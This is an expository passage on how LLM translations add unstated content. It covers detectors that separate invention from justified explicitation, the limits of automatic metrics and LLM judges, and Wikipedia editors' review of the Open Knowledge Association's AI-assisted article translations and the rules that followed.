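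LLMs sometimes add explanations without being told to, as with the "shop" that Vasileva and Sim accepted in Italian. Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of asking for adaptation in the prompt. They had models translate sentences with culture-specific items, taken from novels in five languages, in 12 translation directions. One prompt gave no strategy. A "communicative" prompt asked for a natural and culturally appropriate translation for the new readers. A "semantic" prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning and discouraged adding unstated information. GPT-5-nano scored the translations from 1 to 7.

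Without a strategy, most models' translations were closer to their semantic versions than to their communicative ones. The communicative prompt had these effects on three of the models:

| Model | Naturalness | Cultural adaptation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.61 → 4.94 | 5.17 → 5.19 | 5.10 → 4.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.64 → 4.83 | 5.12 → 5.14 | 4.97 → 4.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.80 → 4.71 | 5.30 → 5.20 | 5.07 → 4.72 |

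Yuan and colleagues tested 11 models with these prompts, one of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 comparisons. Naturalness rose in 11 comparisons and fidelity fell in 10. The cultural adaptation score rose in seven and fell in five, with an average change close to zero. The models wrote more freely when asked to adapt, but by this measure they did not handle the cultural items any better.

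But the measure is rough. On cultural adaptation, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings, and two human annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with each other, so changes of a few hundredths of a point mean little. Fidelity in this study means keeping the literal content, so a lower score could reflect justified explanations as well as inventions. Newer models may also follow such prompts better.

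Yuan and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions about how to translate the cultural items. Models translated sentences better if they had answered the related questions correctly, but they still translated some of those sentences badly, so lack of knowledge was not the only cause of bad translations.

In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), human raters gave LLM translations 2.20 out of 3 for holidays and 2.19 for cultural concepts, but 1.65 for idioms and 1.45 for puns. Holidays often have an established name in the other language, whereas a pun usually needs a new joke. An earlier study with the same main title (2025) found that human revision improved the translations in every language it covered, and that deciding whether to keep or adapt an English term was a recurring difficulty.

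Automatic scores are a poor guide to whether an addition is justified. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) tested common sentence-level metrics on expressions with cultural meanings and found that the metrics often missed systematic distortions. A developer who relies on these metrics could make a model adapt more freely without noticing that it had started to change what authors said.

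## A translation company's attempt to separate invention from clarification

Vasileva and Sim's study began with a discrepancy in quality scores at their company, Language Weaver. The company's quality estimation models, which sort translations into categories, were rating some LLM output "good" that a human had labeled only "adequate". Translators who looked at these segments found fluent extra content that the models had missed. Some of it was invented, but some was explanation that a good human translator might have added. Vasileva and Sim had some success detecting the extra content, but they found no automatic way to tell inventions from clarifications.

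### Four grades of extra text

They sort overgenerations into four grades:

| Grade | What is extra | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Endlessly repeated words or symbols | The Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") dozens of times in a row |
| Detached | All or almost all of the output | An apology for not translating a segment into Russian |
| Partially detached | A chunk of an otherwise relevant output | "Translation into Italian:" in front of the translation |
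| Minimally detached | A word or short phrase in a largely correct translation | "North Korea's" in the Dutch sentence about a missile program |

Vasileva and Sim adapted the top three grades from categories in research on NMT models. They added the lowest grade because LLMs kept inserting a couple of plausible words that fitted the sentence perfectly.

Vasileva and Sim avoid calling all extra text hallucination because some of it is correct and useful. They prefer the word "confabulation" for fabricated content. But their grades measure only the amount of extra text, and a larger amount can be less harmful. For a request to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model's output was a note that a fraction needs no translation, followed by a version with Japanese characters. Vasileva and Sim class that output as detached, two grades above an invented country. The invented "North Korea's" and the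 "shop" they accepted after "Al's" would both be minimally detached, so the scale does not distinguish them.

### A quality score and a word aligner

One of their two detectors is a modified version of the company's quality estimation model:

1. They started from a multilingual language model, XLM-R Large, that the company had trained on about 850,000 labelled translations in 29 language pairs. It gives each translation a score from 0 to 2.
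2. They trained it further on synthetic overgenerations in 13 language pairs, so that it learned to give lower scores to translations with extra content.
3. They chose a new threshold for deciding when a score indicates an overgeneration.

This detector scores the whole segment, so it cannot show which words are extra.

The other detector, CheckAlign, looks for the words themselves. It uses AwesomeAlign, a program that links words across languages by comparing their embeddings, and which Vasileva and Sim tuned for English and Italian. CheckAlign works in three steps:

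1. Link the words of the source to the words of the translation.
2. Go through the translation in order and mark every word without a link.
3. Flag the segment if at least *n* unlinked words stand next to each other.

The published results use *n* = 2. At this setting, "the town hall is closed for repairs" sets off an alarm because "for" and "repairs" are adjacent and unlinked. "The historic town hall is closed" passes because "historic" stands alone. Setting *n* to 1 would catch "historic", but it would also flag every isolated word the aligner had failed to link, and Vasileva and Sim found that this caused too many false alarms.

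Their ensemble flags a segment if either detector does, so it finds everything that either one finds but also raises all the false alarms of both.

Earlier studies had also counted unlinked words but interpreted them in different ways. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) treated unlinked words in a translation as possible insertions with no basis in the source, and found consistently more of them with GPT models than with conventional systems. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (2023) treated unlinked words in the source as a sign of freer translation, and also found more of them with GPT models. A free rendering can leave words unlinked on both sides, so a high count may mean invention, good style or both.

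Ordinary aligners can also make the opposite mistake. Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, point out that most aligners are built on the assumption that the translation is correct, so if a model mistranslates "cat" as "dog", they will link the two words because they find no better match. OTTAWA adds an imaginary "null" word to the source and places it at a middling distance from every target word, normally the median of all the distances between source and target words. Suppose the median is 0.6. "Closed" is a good match for "fermée" because it lies only 0.1 away. "Repairs" lies at least 0.7 from every French word, so its best link is probably to the null word.

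On HalOmi, where guessing would score 0.5, OTTAWA scored 0.91 for detecting hallucinations in high-resource languages, compared with 0.81 for the best ordinary aligners. In low-resource languages it scored only 0.67, well below BLASER-QE's 0.79. It was also worse than ALTI+ at identifying exactly which words were affected.

Measuring quality by alignment can penalize human translators. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) collected translations of the same sentences from ChatGPT, other translation software and people. For each sentence, they preferred the translation that left the fewest source words unlinked and rejected the one that left the most. Most of the preferred translations came from ChatGPT, and a large share of the human ones were rejected. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that human translations have quality problems,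 but a measure that rewards literal translation would produce the same pattern. Counting unlinked source words would also miss "closed for repairs", because every French word has an English counterpart.

### How the detectors did on different kinds of text

Vasileva and Sim used seven test sets. The table gives F1 scores for six of them.

| Test set | Segments | With overgeneration | Quality estimation | CheckAlign | Ensemble |
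|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems seen by the company's R&D team | 955 | 239 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Problems reported from post-editing | 44 | 22 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Artificial prefixes such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation" | 695 | 695 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Output from WMT's 2024 task | 4,901 | 54 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Hallucinations from the German–English corpus | 380 | 380 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
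| Minimally detached | 197 | 22 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

On the remaining set, 92 segments from a customer's prototype, the ensemble scored 0.98 and quality estimation alone 0.93.

The ensemble reached an F1 of 0.82 over all the data, but it would probably score lower in use. Nearly three quarters of the overgenerations come from the two sets that contain only overgenerations, and a detector that flagged every segment would score 1.00 on both.

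The WMT set includes sound translations, but they are easy ones. Vasileva and Sim looked for overgenerations among segments that human annotators had scored from 0 to 10 out of 100, and took their sound examples from segments scored 100. Most of the overgenerations were refusals or comments. A good translation with one invented phrase would probably score in between, so the set is unlikely to contain many such translations.

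On the R&D set, the ensemble did worse than quality estimation alone. The published precision and recall imply that quality estimation found about 129 of the 239 overgenerations with only about three false alarms. Adding CheckAlign found about 50 more but also added more than 300 false alarms, roughly six for each new find. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed invention does and who has to read the alarms.

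CheckAlign's false alarm rate also varied widely between datasets. It wrongly flagged about 44% of the sound segments in the R&D set and 34% in the minimally detached set, but only about seven of the 4,847 sound segments from WMT. Vasileva and Sim do not explain the gap. Language alone is unlikely to account for it, since both the R&D and WMT sets include Chinese. Translations with perfect scores may be unusually literal, but that hardly seems enough to explain so large a gap. A company that installed CheckAlign would have to measure the rate on its own texts.

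### The hardest set

The 197 minimally detached segments are English–Italian translations of general text, made by LLMs in 2023. Translators had written comments on them, which Vasileva and Sim converted into error labels. For example, "part of the sentence omitted" became "omission". This gave them 22 overgenerations, so few that the recall of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.90.

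Quality estimation found four of the 22 and raised no false alarms. CheckAlign found 17 and raised all 59 false alarms. Using both together found no more than 17, so CheckAlign had also found the four that quality estimation did.

Vasileva and Sim say that the five overgenerations it missed were each one word long. They print four of them:

- "A view of the sea" became "a breathtaking view of the sea".
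- A "large, color screen" became large "and bright".
- "At least give us an option" became "Please give us the option".
- "These are it", about a garment with pockets and a soft waistband, became "these trousers are perfect".

"And bright" is also two words in Italian ("e luminoso"), so CheckAlign presumably linked one of them to something in the English. The four examples also differ in seriousness. "Bright" adds a claim the seller did not make about the product, while "please" changes only the tone. "Trousers" may not be an invention, because the pockets and waistband suggest trousers. Shorts or a skirt would also fit, but the rest of the product page would settle the question. Counting "trousers" as an error also seems inconsistent with accepting "shop" after "Al's".

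The false alarms mostly show how loosely words correspond between languages. In one advertisement, children "get" 56 dinosaur-themed pieces. The Italian translation uses three words for "get", "avranno a disposizione" ("will have at their disposal"), and CheckAlign flagged the extra words. In another segment, "keeping our fingers crossed that" became "we keep our fingers crossed and hope that". Vasileva and Sim could not decide whether "and hope" should count as an overgeneration.

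They judged that only three of the 59 false alarms were strictly explicitation, so even a perfect filter for explicitation would have raised precision only from 22% to 23%. A better aligner would have helped far more on this set.

Some of the 59 may also have been real, because the labels come from comments and a translator who didn't comment on an extra phrase may have overlooked it. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke faced a similar uncertainty with their Sinhala detector. It flagged 129 translations by one NMT model, and LaBSE also flagged 36 of them. The other 93 could be fluent hallucinations or false alarms.

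### A country, an abbreviation and a shop

Justified additions are easier to find in newer output. Vasileva and Sim ran CheckAlign on translations that LLMs had made in 2025 of WMT's 2024 test set, and translators confirmed several flagged phrases as good explicitation:

| English | Italian | Meaning of the Italian |
|---|---|---|
| "NSW government architect" | "architetto del governo del New South Wales" | architect of the government of New South Wales |
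| "Biden's DOJ" | "il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden" | Biden's Department of Justice |
| "a hospital A&E" | "al pronto soccorso di un ospedale" | in a hospital's emergency room |
| "Al's was around the corner" | "il negozio di Al era dietro l'angolo" | Al's shop was around the corner |

In the New South Wales example, CheckAlign flagged the words "del New South". It had evidently linked "NSW" to "Wales", which left the other words without a match. Any abbreviation that expands into several words can be flagged in the same way.

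A list of abbreviations could clear many of these cases, provided that the document confirms the meaning. "NSW" can also stand for Naval Special Warfare, a branch of the US Navy, but the surrounding passage is about town planning and suburban councils, which rules that out. The DOJ case is simpler because the passage opens with the department's full name.

"North Korea's" would be recoverable from context if the previous sentence named North Korea as the country that "its" refers to, even though the addition looks like the opposite of these examples. If the previous sentence is about Iran, the accusation in the translation is against the wrong country. Vasileva and Sim warn that the name could be politically insensitive, but they don't print the previous sentence.

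A detector that reads one segment at a time receives the same input in both situations, so it has to give the same result. More training on isolated segments cannot change that. The translation model may also have received only this sentence. If so, it based the country name on its training data, and the name could be correct only by chance.

"Al's shop" has the same weakness. From the sentence alone, Al's could be a bar, a barber's or Al's house. Vasileva and Sim print the surrounding passages for the three abbreviations but not for Al's. If Al's is a bar in the story, "shop" is an invention, as the wrong country would be, though a less serious one. Their clearest example of invention and their most interesting example of clarification both depend on text outside the sentence.

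### Letting the detector see the document and the brief

A judge that lacks context should at least be able to report that. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of LLM translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, gives LLM judges this option. They are given a Pali passage, three reference translations and the translation to be checked. The labels they can choose include "valid variation", which covers defensible expansions, and "unsure, context needed", for passages that nobody could judge fairly without the wider text. The sentence about the missile program belongs under the second label. A company that used this label could send only such cases to someone with the whole document.

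Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* that showing raters the document is not enough by itself. They assembled Korean documents from segments translated by different systems, so the style and word choice kept changing. Ten professional translators scored segments in these mixed documents and in ordinary ones. The mixed documents averaged 86.9 out of 100 and the ordinary ones 86.1, and the error marks were much the same. Yet raters shown matched passages and asked to pick the one by a single translator were right 87% of the time.

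Kim and colleagues conclude that people notice the inconsistency but have nowhere to record it in the standard procedure. Their experiment did not test additions, but it suggests that annotators judging additions in context need an explicit question, such as whether anything in the document supports the extra words.

Automatic metrics have more trouble with long texts. Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, tested metrics on errors that appear only across sentences and found that none really captured a document's coherence. Windows of about three sentences gave the best compromise, and LLM-based scorers did badly on longer inputs. A three-sentence window would be enough to tell which country "its" refers to if the country appears just before, but not if it appears only in the headline.

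Some newer systems also receive a form of brief. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), both the translation model and the LLM that marks errors in its output receive the user's instruction about tone and context. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) connects this kind of prompting with skopos theory, since a prompt can state the purpose and audience that a translator would find in a brief.

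An evaluator without the brief may prefer the wrong translation. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), Lai and Li had GPT-5.2 translate four Spanish newspaper editorials into Chinese. Translations from a prompt modelled on a brief ranked highest in human evaluation, but those from the plain prompt scored best on automatic metrics. Lai and Li attribute this to the metrics' reliance on a single reference translation. Using an LLM as the judge does not solve the problem, since Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas found in *Creativity Bias* (2026) that LLM judges of literary translation systematically penalised creative and culturally appropriate solutions.

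### Asking for a reason

Another approach is to make a model explain why an addition is acceptable. *TermJudge* (2026) does something close to this for technical terms in documents translated from English into French:

1. A program compares each translated term with a glossary, or with the translation that the system uses most often. Most matches pass without further checks.
2. If a term differs, an LLM decides whether it is an error. It sees the preceding segments, the glossary entry and earlier translations of the same concept.
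3. If it is not an error, a further prompt asks whether the difference makes sense in the document. The LLM must choose from ten labels. Seven of them, including "explicitation" and "first mention", justify the difference, and three count it as an inconsistency.

In a talk about language technology, for example, one system translated "annotation" as "annotation humaine" ("human annotation"). The judge accepted this as explicitation, reasoning that this was the term's first mention and the adjective clarified it. But that reasoning gives no evidence that people did the annotation, and it would seem just as plausible if software had done it and the French were false.

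Human labels for 3,373 terms in geoscience articles provide a partial test. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, flagged 61% of the errors, and 63% of its flags were right. It did much better on translations that altered the content through additions, omissions or garbling, flagging 215 of 227. But it usually assigned the wrong error type, and in 126 cases it labelled the translation as a real term for a neighbouring concept.

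The judge was weakest on invented calques, word-for-word renderings that no specialist uses, and accepted 40 of 65. In one case it defended the French for "rate and state friction" as an established term in the field, though the human annotators had marked it as an invention. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The human labels did not separate justified variations from other correct translations, so they cannot show how often the judge's "justified" verdicts are right.

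A model's confident explanation can contradict the source. In an older example from *The Two Sides of the Coin* (2024), Llama 3 had to find the hallucination in a pair of translations and explain its choice. The German sentence was about a "Wirtschaftsprüferin", which one translation rendered as a male auditor and the other as a female auditor. Llama chose "female" as the hallucination and explained that the source did not support it, although the ending "-in" means that the auditor is a woman.

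A stricter method, which none of these studies tested, would require the judge to quote the source words that support each addition. A program could then check that the quotation appears in the source document. The judge could quote the German noun for the auditor and the opening of the passage for "Department of Justice". It would have nothing to quote for "closed for repairs", but nothing for "the French national holiday" either, because that addition rests on what French readers know. Such additions would need support from a reference work and evidence that the source's readers share the knowledge.

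Vasileva and Sim suggest having human reviewers pick out the flagged segments that are correct, then training a classifier on their work. In their hardest set, three of 76 flagged segments were explicitations. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 25,000 flagged segments to collect 1,000 examples. Output from newer models should yield more, and *PETra* already contains 3,754 explicitations by human translators, though no inventions to compare them with. Reviewers would also need the documents the segments came from to tell, for example, whose missile program a segment refers to.

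## Invented content in AI translations of Wikipedia articles

Vasileva and Sim's detectors processed one sentence at a time, whereas people who review a Wikipedia translation can read the whole original article and often the sources it cites. In January 2026, editors of English Wikipedia did this for translations from the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit that pays people to translate articles with LLMs. In March, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that the editors had found swapped sources, unsourced sentences, and paragraphs citing unrelated material.

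OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told the editors on Wikipedia's Administrators' noticeboard that its translators had created over 13,000 articles, including 4,800 in English. An AI assistant run by the search company Kagi (2026) copied the discussion on 21 February, before it closed.

### The translators' instructions

The public instructions from OKA, as they stood in April 2026, set out these steps:

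1. Choose an article, usually from OKA's list, and check that English Wikipedia doesn't already have one like it.
2. Check the references. If parts of the article have none, leave those parts out, find new sources for them, or choose another article.
3. Paste the article's code into Claude or ChatGPT with a ready-made prompt.
4. Copy the output into a Google document and then into a draft on Wikipedia.
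5. Proofread everything, check each link and reference by hand, and make sure that the model hasn't invented anything.

The prompt tells the model not to add text that wasn't in the original. That instruction seems to date from 26 January, when an editor suggested it and Zimmermann replied that he had added it. The translators whose work the editors criticised therefore probably used a prompt without it. Until that month, OKA also recommended Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI. The reports don't identify which model produced any particular error.

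OKA's instructions also encourage translators to expand existing articles, combine material from several languages and find sources for unsourced passages. A translator following them may therefore have added a paragraph that has no counterpart in the French.

404 Media quotes a different instruction, to paste an article's opening section into Gemini or ChatGPT and keep any improvements. This instruction comes from a campaign to simplify the openings of existing articles, not from the translation procedure.

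A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, or two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota. OKA's *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), which Zimmermann wrote, describes a study of 119 articles that took 1,068 hours of work, or about nine hours each. At 20 articles a week, a translator would have less than a quarter of that time for each article.

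### What the editors found

Editors had complained about OKA's translations since October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. One complaint from that month, which 404 Media quotes, was about translators who had poor English and didn't read through their work. It concerned ordinary machine translation.

The complaints in January 2026 were more often about invented content. One English article had a passage on river transport where the French article had only an empty section. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited page 147 of a book for the family's origins, but Ilyas Lebleu, a French-speaking editor, found that the page didn't mention the family.

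Lebleu then checked the first five articles from French in Wikipedia's category of OKA translations:

- **20,000 Colombian peso note:** very accurate.
- **1824 Saint-Louis coal mine disaster:** a few changed words, but a very good translation.
- **16 May 1877 crisis:** also very good, except that a citation of one offline source had become a citation of another, without explanation.
- **1914 French mobilization:** some unsourced paragraphs had grown longer in translation. A new sentence gave reservists two years of training, although the article later explained that the length of service had varied.
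- **1879 French Senate election:** about half the article had no counterpart in the French. The new text cited two pages of a dictionary of ministers for the electoral system, but those pages were about men who had died long before the election.

Lebleu concluded that the average OKA translation was "certainly good", but that errors remained, especially where the original had unsourced paragraphs or empty sections. 404 Media reports the errors but not this conclusion or the number of articles. Another editor checked one article translated from Polish, and the discussion mentions other articles with problems, but nobody seems to have checked a random sample.

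### Where the errors came from

Comparing a translation with the original shows whether something is new, but not who or what added it. The reports support only a partial sorting:

| Error | In the original? | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced paragraphs on the 1914 mobilisation | Yes | The French article |
| The new sentence about reservists | No | Model or translator |
| The new half of the 1879 election article | No | Probably a translator's decision, but an LLM may have written the text |
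| The passage on river transport | No | Model or translator |
| The replaced source for the 1877 crisis | No | Model or translator |
| "Rounded windows" in the Polish article, which mentions only windows | No | The translator accepted the mistake, but the AI draft may have contained it |
| Page 147 for the La Bourdonnaye family | Not reported | Unknown |

The entry for the 1879 election relies on Zimmermann's account. In OKA's article, he says that in the most serious case, a translator added content that wasn't in the source, including a citation of an unrelated page. He calls this a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation. He doesn't name the Wikipedia article, but his description fits the one on the 1879 election. An editor in the discussion blamed the same translator for using an LLM without checking for hallucinations. Both accounts could be right if the translator decided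 to add a section and had a chatbot write it.

The clearest evidence of model use is in a translation about Acadian folklore. An editor found a phrase that wasn't in the French, along with Markdown formatting, which chatbots commonly use and Wikipedia doesn't, so some of the text had evidently passed through a chatbot. But the invented phrase, "rich in preserve a rich and varied folklore", is unusually clumsy for an LLM and looks more like a careless merger of two versions.

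None of the reported errors can therefore be attributed to a model with certainty, despite 404 Media's headline. Zimmermann also agreed that two translators had caused quite a few of the problems. If the models had produced invented content at random, the errors would probably have been spread more evenly among translators, so how these two used the models or checked the output seems to have mattered.

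Without the AI draft, it is unclear whether the model added "rounded" or the translator added it later, perhaps with another tool. OKA's translators save their drafts in Google documents, so some of this evidence may still exist. For a whole new section, an investigator would also need the prompt, because a model asked to expand an article is no longer just translating.

### Checking a claim against its citation

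Wikipedia requires a supporting source for any claim that someone might challenge, so a reviewer can check whether a claim in the translation appears in the original article and whether the cited source supports it. A translator of fiction or advertising often has to judge whether an addition suits the text's purpose, without a document to check it against.

If a claim in the translation is neither in the original article nor supported by the cited source, it is an error, whoever added it. If the claim is new but the cited source supports it, it may be a useful expansion, although the article is then more than a translation. If the claim is in the original but the cited source doesn't support it, the translation has faithfully reproduced an error in the original.

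Under this brief, adding "the French national holiday" after "14 July" would hardly need a citation, because few people would dispute it. An added claim such as "closed for repairs" would need a citation, which a reviewer could look up.

Lebleu could identify the problems in the La Bourdonnaye draft by checking its citation, without comparing the draft with the French article. The draft cited page 147, where the families run alphabetically from Cadelac to Cado. Lebleu found the Bourdonnaye name on page 114, but that page didn't mention the lordship from which, according to the draft, the family came, so correcting the page number would not have been enough.

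Editors disagreed about whether a translator should have to do this. One compared translators to house painters, who aren't responsible for checking whether the house is structurally sound. Another replied that all contributors should at least make sure they aren't spreading misinformation. The first view is close to the usual professional rule that translators should keep an author's mistakes. That rule suits an encyclopedia less well, because readers of the English article will take the claim as Wikipedia's own.

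The practical objection is stronger. Many sources are books that aren't online, and Zimmermann warned that a duty to check all of them would make translation effectively impossible. Both sources in the swap that Lebleu found were offline, so Lebleu could tell that the citation had changed but not whether the new one was wrong. Another editor spent an hour trying to verify four sources. At that rate, an article with 40 sources would take ten hours, longer than the whole job took on average in OKA's study.

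### New rules for translators

Wikipedia's editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. According to 404 Media, an OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

English Wikipedia also tightened its general rules in March 2026. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the ban on using LLMs to generate or rewrite articles. The ban exempts basic copyediting of an editor's own writing and translation of articles from other Wikipedias. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models warns that even when copyediting, an LLM can change a text so that the cited sources no longer support it.

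Translation has separate rules. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, as it stood in mid-March, anyone who puts an LLM translation into a published article must:

- know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate
- find and remove any hallucinations and other breaches of the core content policies
- check the original article's sources, make sure that the translation reflects them fairly, and provide a citation for every claim likely to be challenged
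- follow the usual rules for translations, including crediting the original.

Editors can keep a raw LLM translation in a draft if they label it as needing review. By May, Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation had undergone only minor wording changes. It does not distinguish content invented by the model from content invented by the translator, which is sensible because editors can seldom tell them apart.

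Software checks followed in September. One filter looks for citations that may have come from AI, and another tool warns editors who paste text containing hidden data from a chatbot. The second tool works in Wikipedia's visual editor, but OKA instructs its translators to paste plain text through a Google document into the code editor, so the tool would probably miss their work. The tool detects chatbot use, which the rules allow for translation, rather than invented content.

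OKA changed its own rules too. Zimmermann says translators must now check that the cited sources clearly support a sentence before translating it, and may not add expansions or inferences. This is stricter than Wikipedia's guideline, which requires citations only for claims that someone is likely to challenge. But OKA's public instructions still allowed expansions and new sources in April, so they may have been out of date.

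OKA also began having a second LLM compare each draft with the original. Zimmermann told 404 Media that this seemed highly effective but gave no figures, and agreed that it couldn't replace human review. The comparison should catch the passage on river transport, because nothing in the French article corresponds to it. It wouldn't catch a false citation that was already in the French article. OKA is also considering having translators review one another's work before publication.

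### What human reviewers catch and miss

In OKA's study, translators modified 27% of the AI-generated text before publication. Of their corrections, 74% addressed problems that the AI had introduced and 26% addressed weaknesses already in the original article. Only 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning, and Zimmermann doesn't say how many of those were inventions. The study covers only what translators corrected, and they probably missed some errors, since Riley and colleagues found that even professionals overlook many on a first pass.

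Zimmermann also says that editors flagged well under 1% of 10,000 articles for problems like these. That figure depends on how many articles anyone checked closely. In one case, several reviewers had passed a draft before another found serious problems in it. An editor who reviews new articles said that OKA's drafts are long and mostly sound, and that comparing text with sources isn't part of the reviewers' job. Another reviewer had accepted several drafts without looking specifically for translation errors.

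Lebleu's check suggests the true rate may be higher. If 1% of articles had a problem as serious as the one in the 1879 election article, a check of five articles would find such a problem only about 5% of the time. But five articles from one language are far too few to estimate the rate, and most of OKA's articles are on other Wikipedias.

According to Zimmermann, fluent drafts let translators spend less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking facts and citations. But awkward sentences are also a sign to reviewers that something may be wrong. A fluent paragraph about the electoral system lacks that sign, and a precise page number makes it look more reliable. Readers who know only English can notice a garbled phrase about folklore, but they have to check the cited book to catch a false citation.

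Reviewers also raise false alarms. The editor who checked the Polish article, about a street and its houses, didn't speak Polish and relied on Google Translate. This was enough to find that the translation credited architects with building a house they had only designed. The editor also questioned a "glazed staircase", and a Polish speaker at first agreed that "glazed" was wrong. Then someone looked up the house on Google Street View and saw that the middle of the front was all windows. The Polish speaker withdrew the objection, but another editor still thought "glazed" suggested a coat of lacquer.
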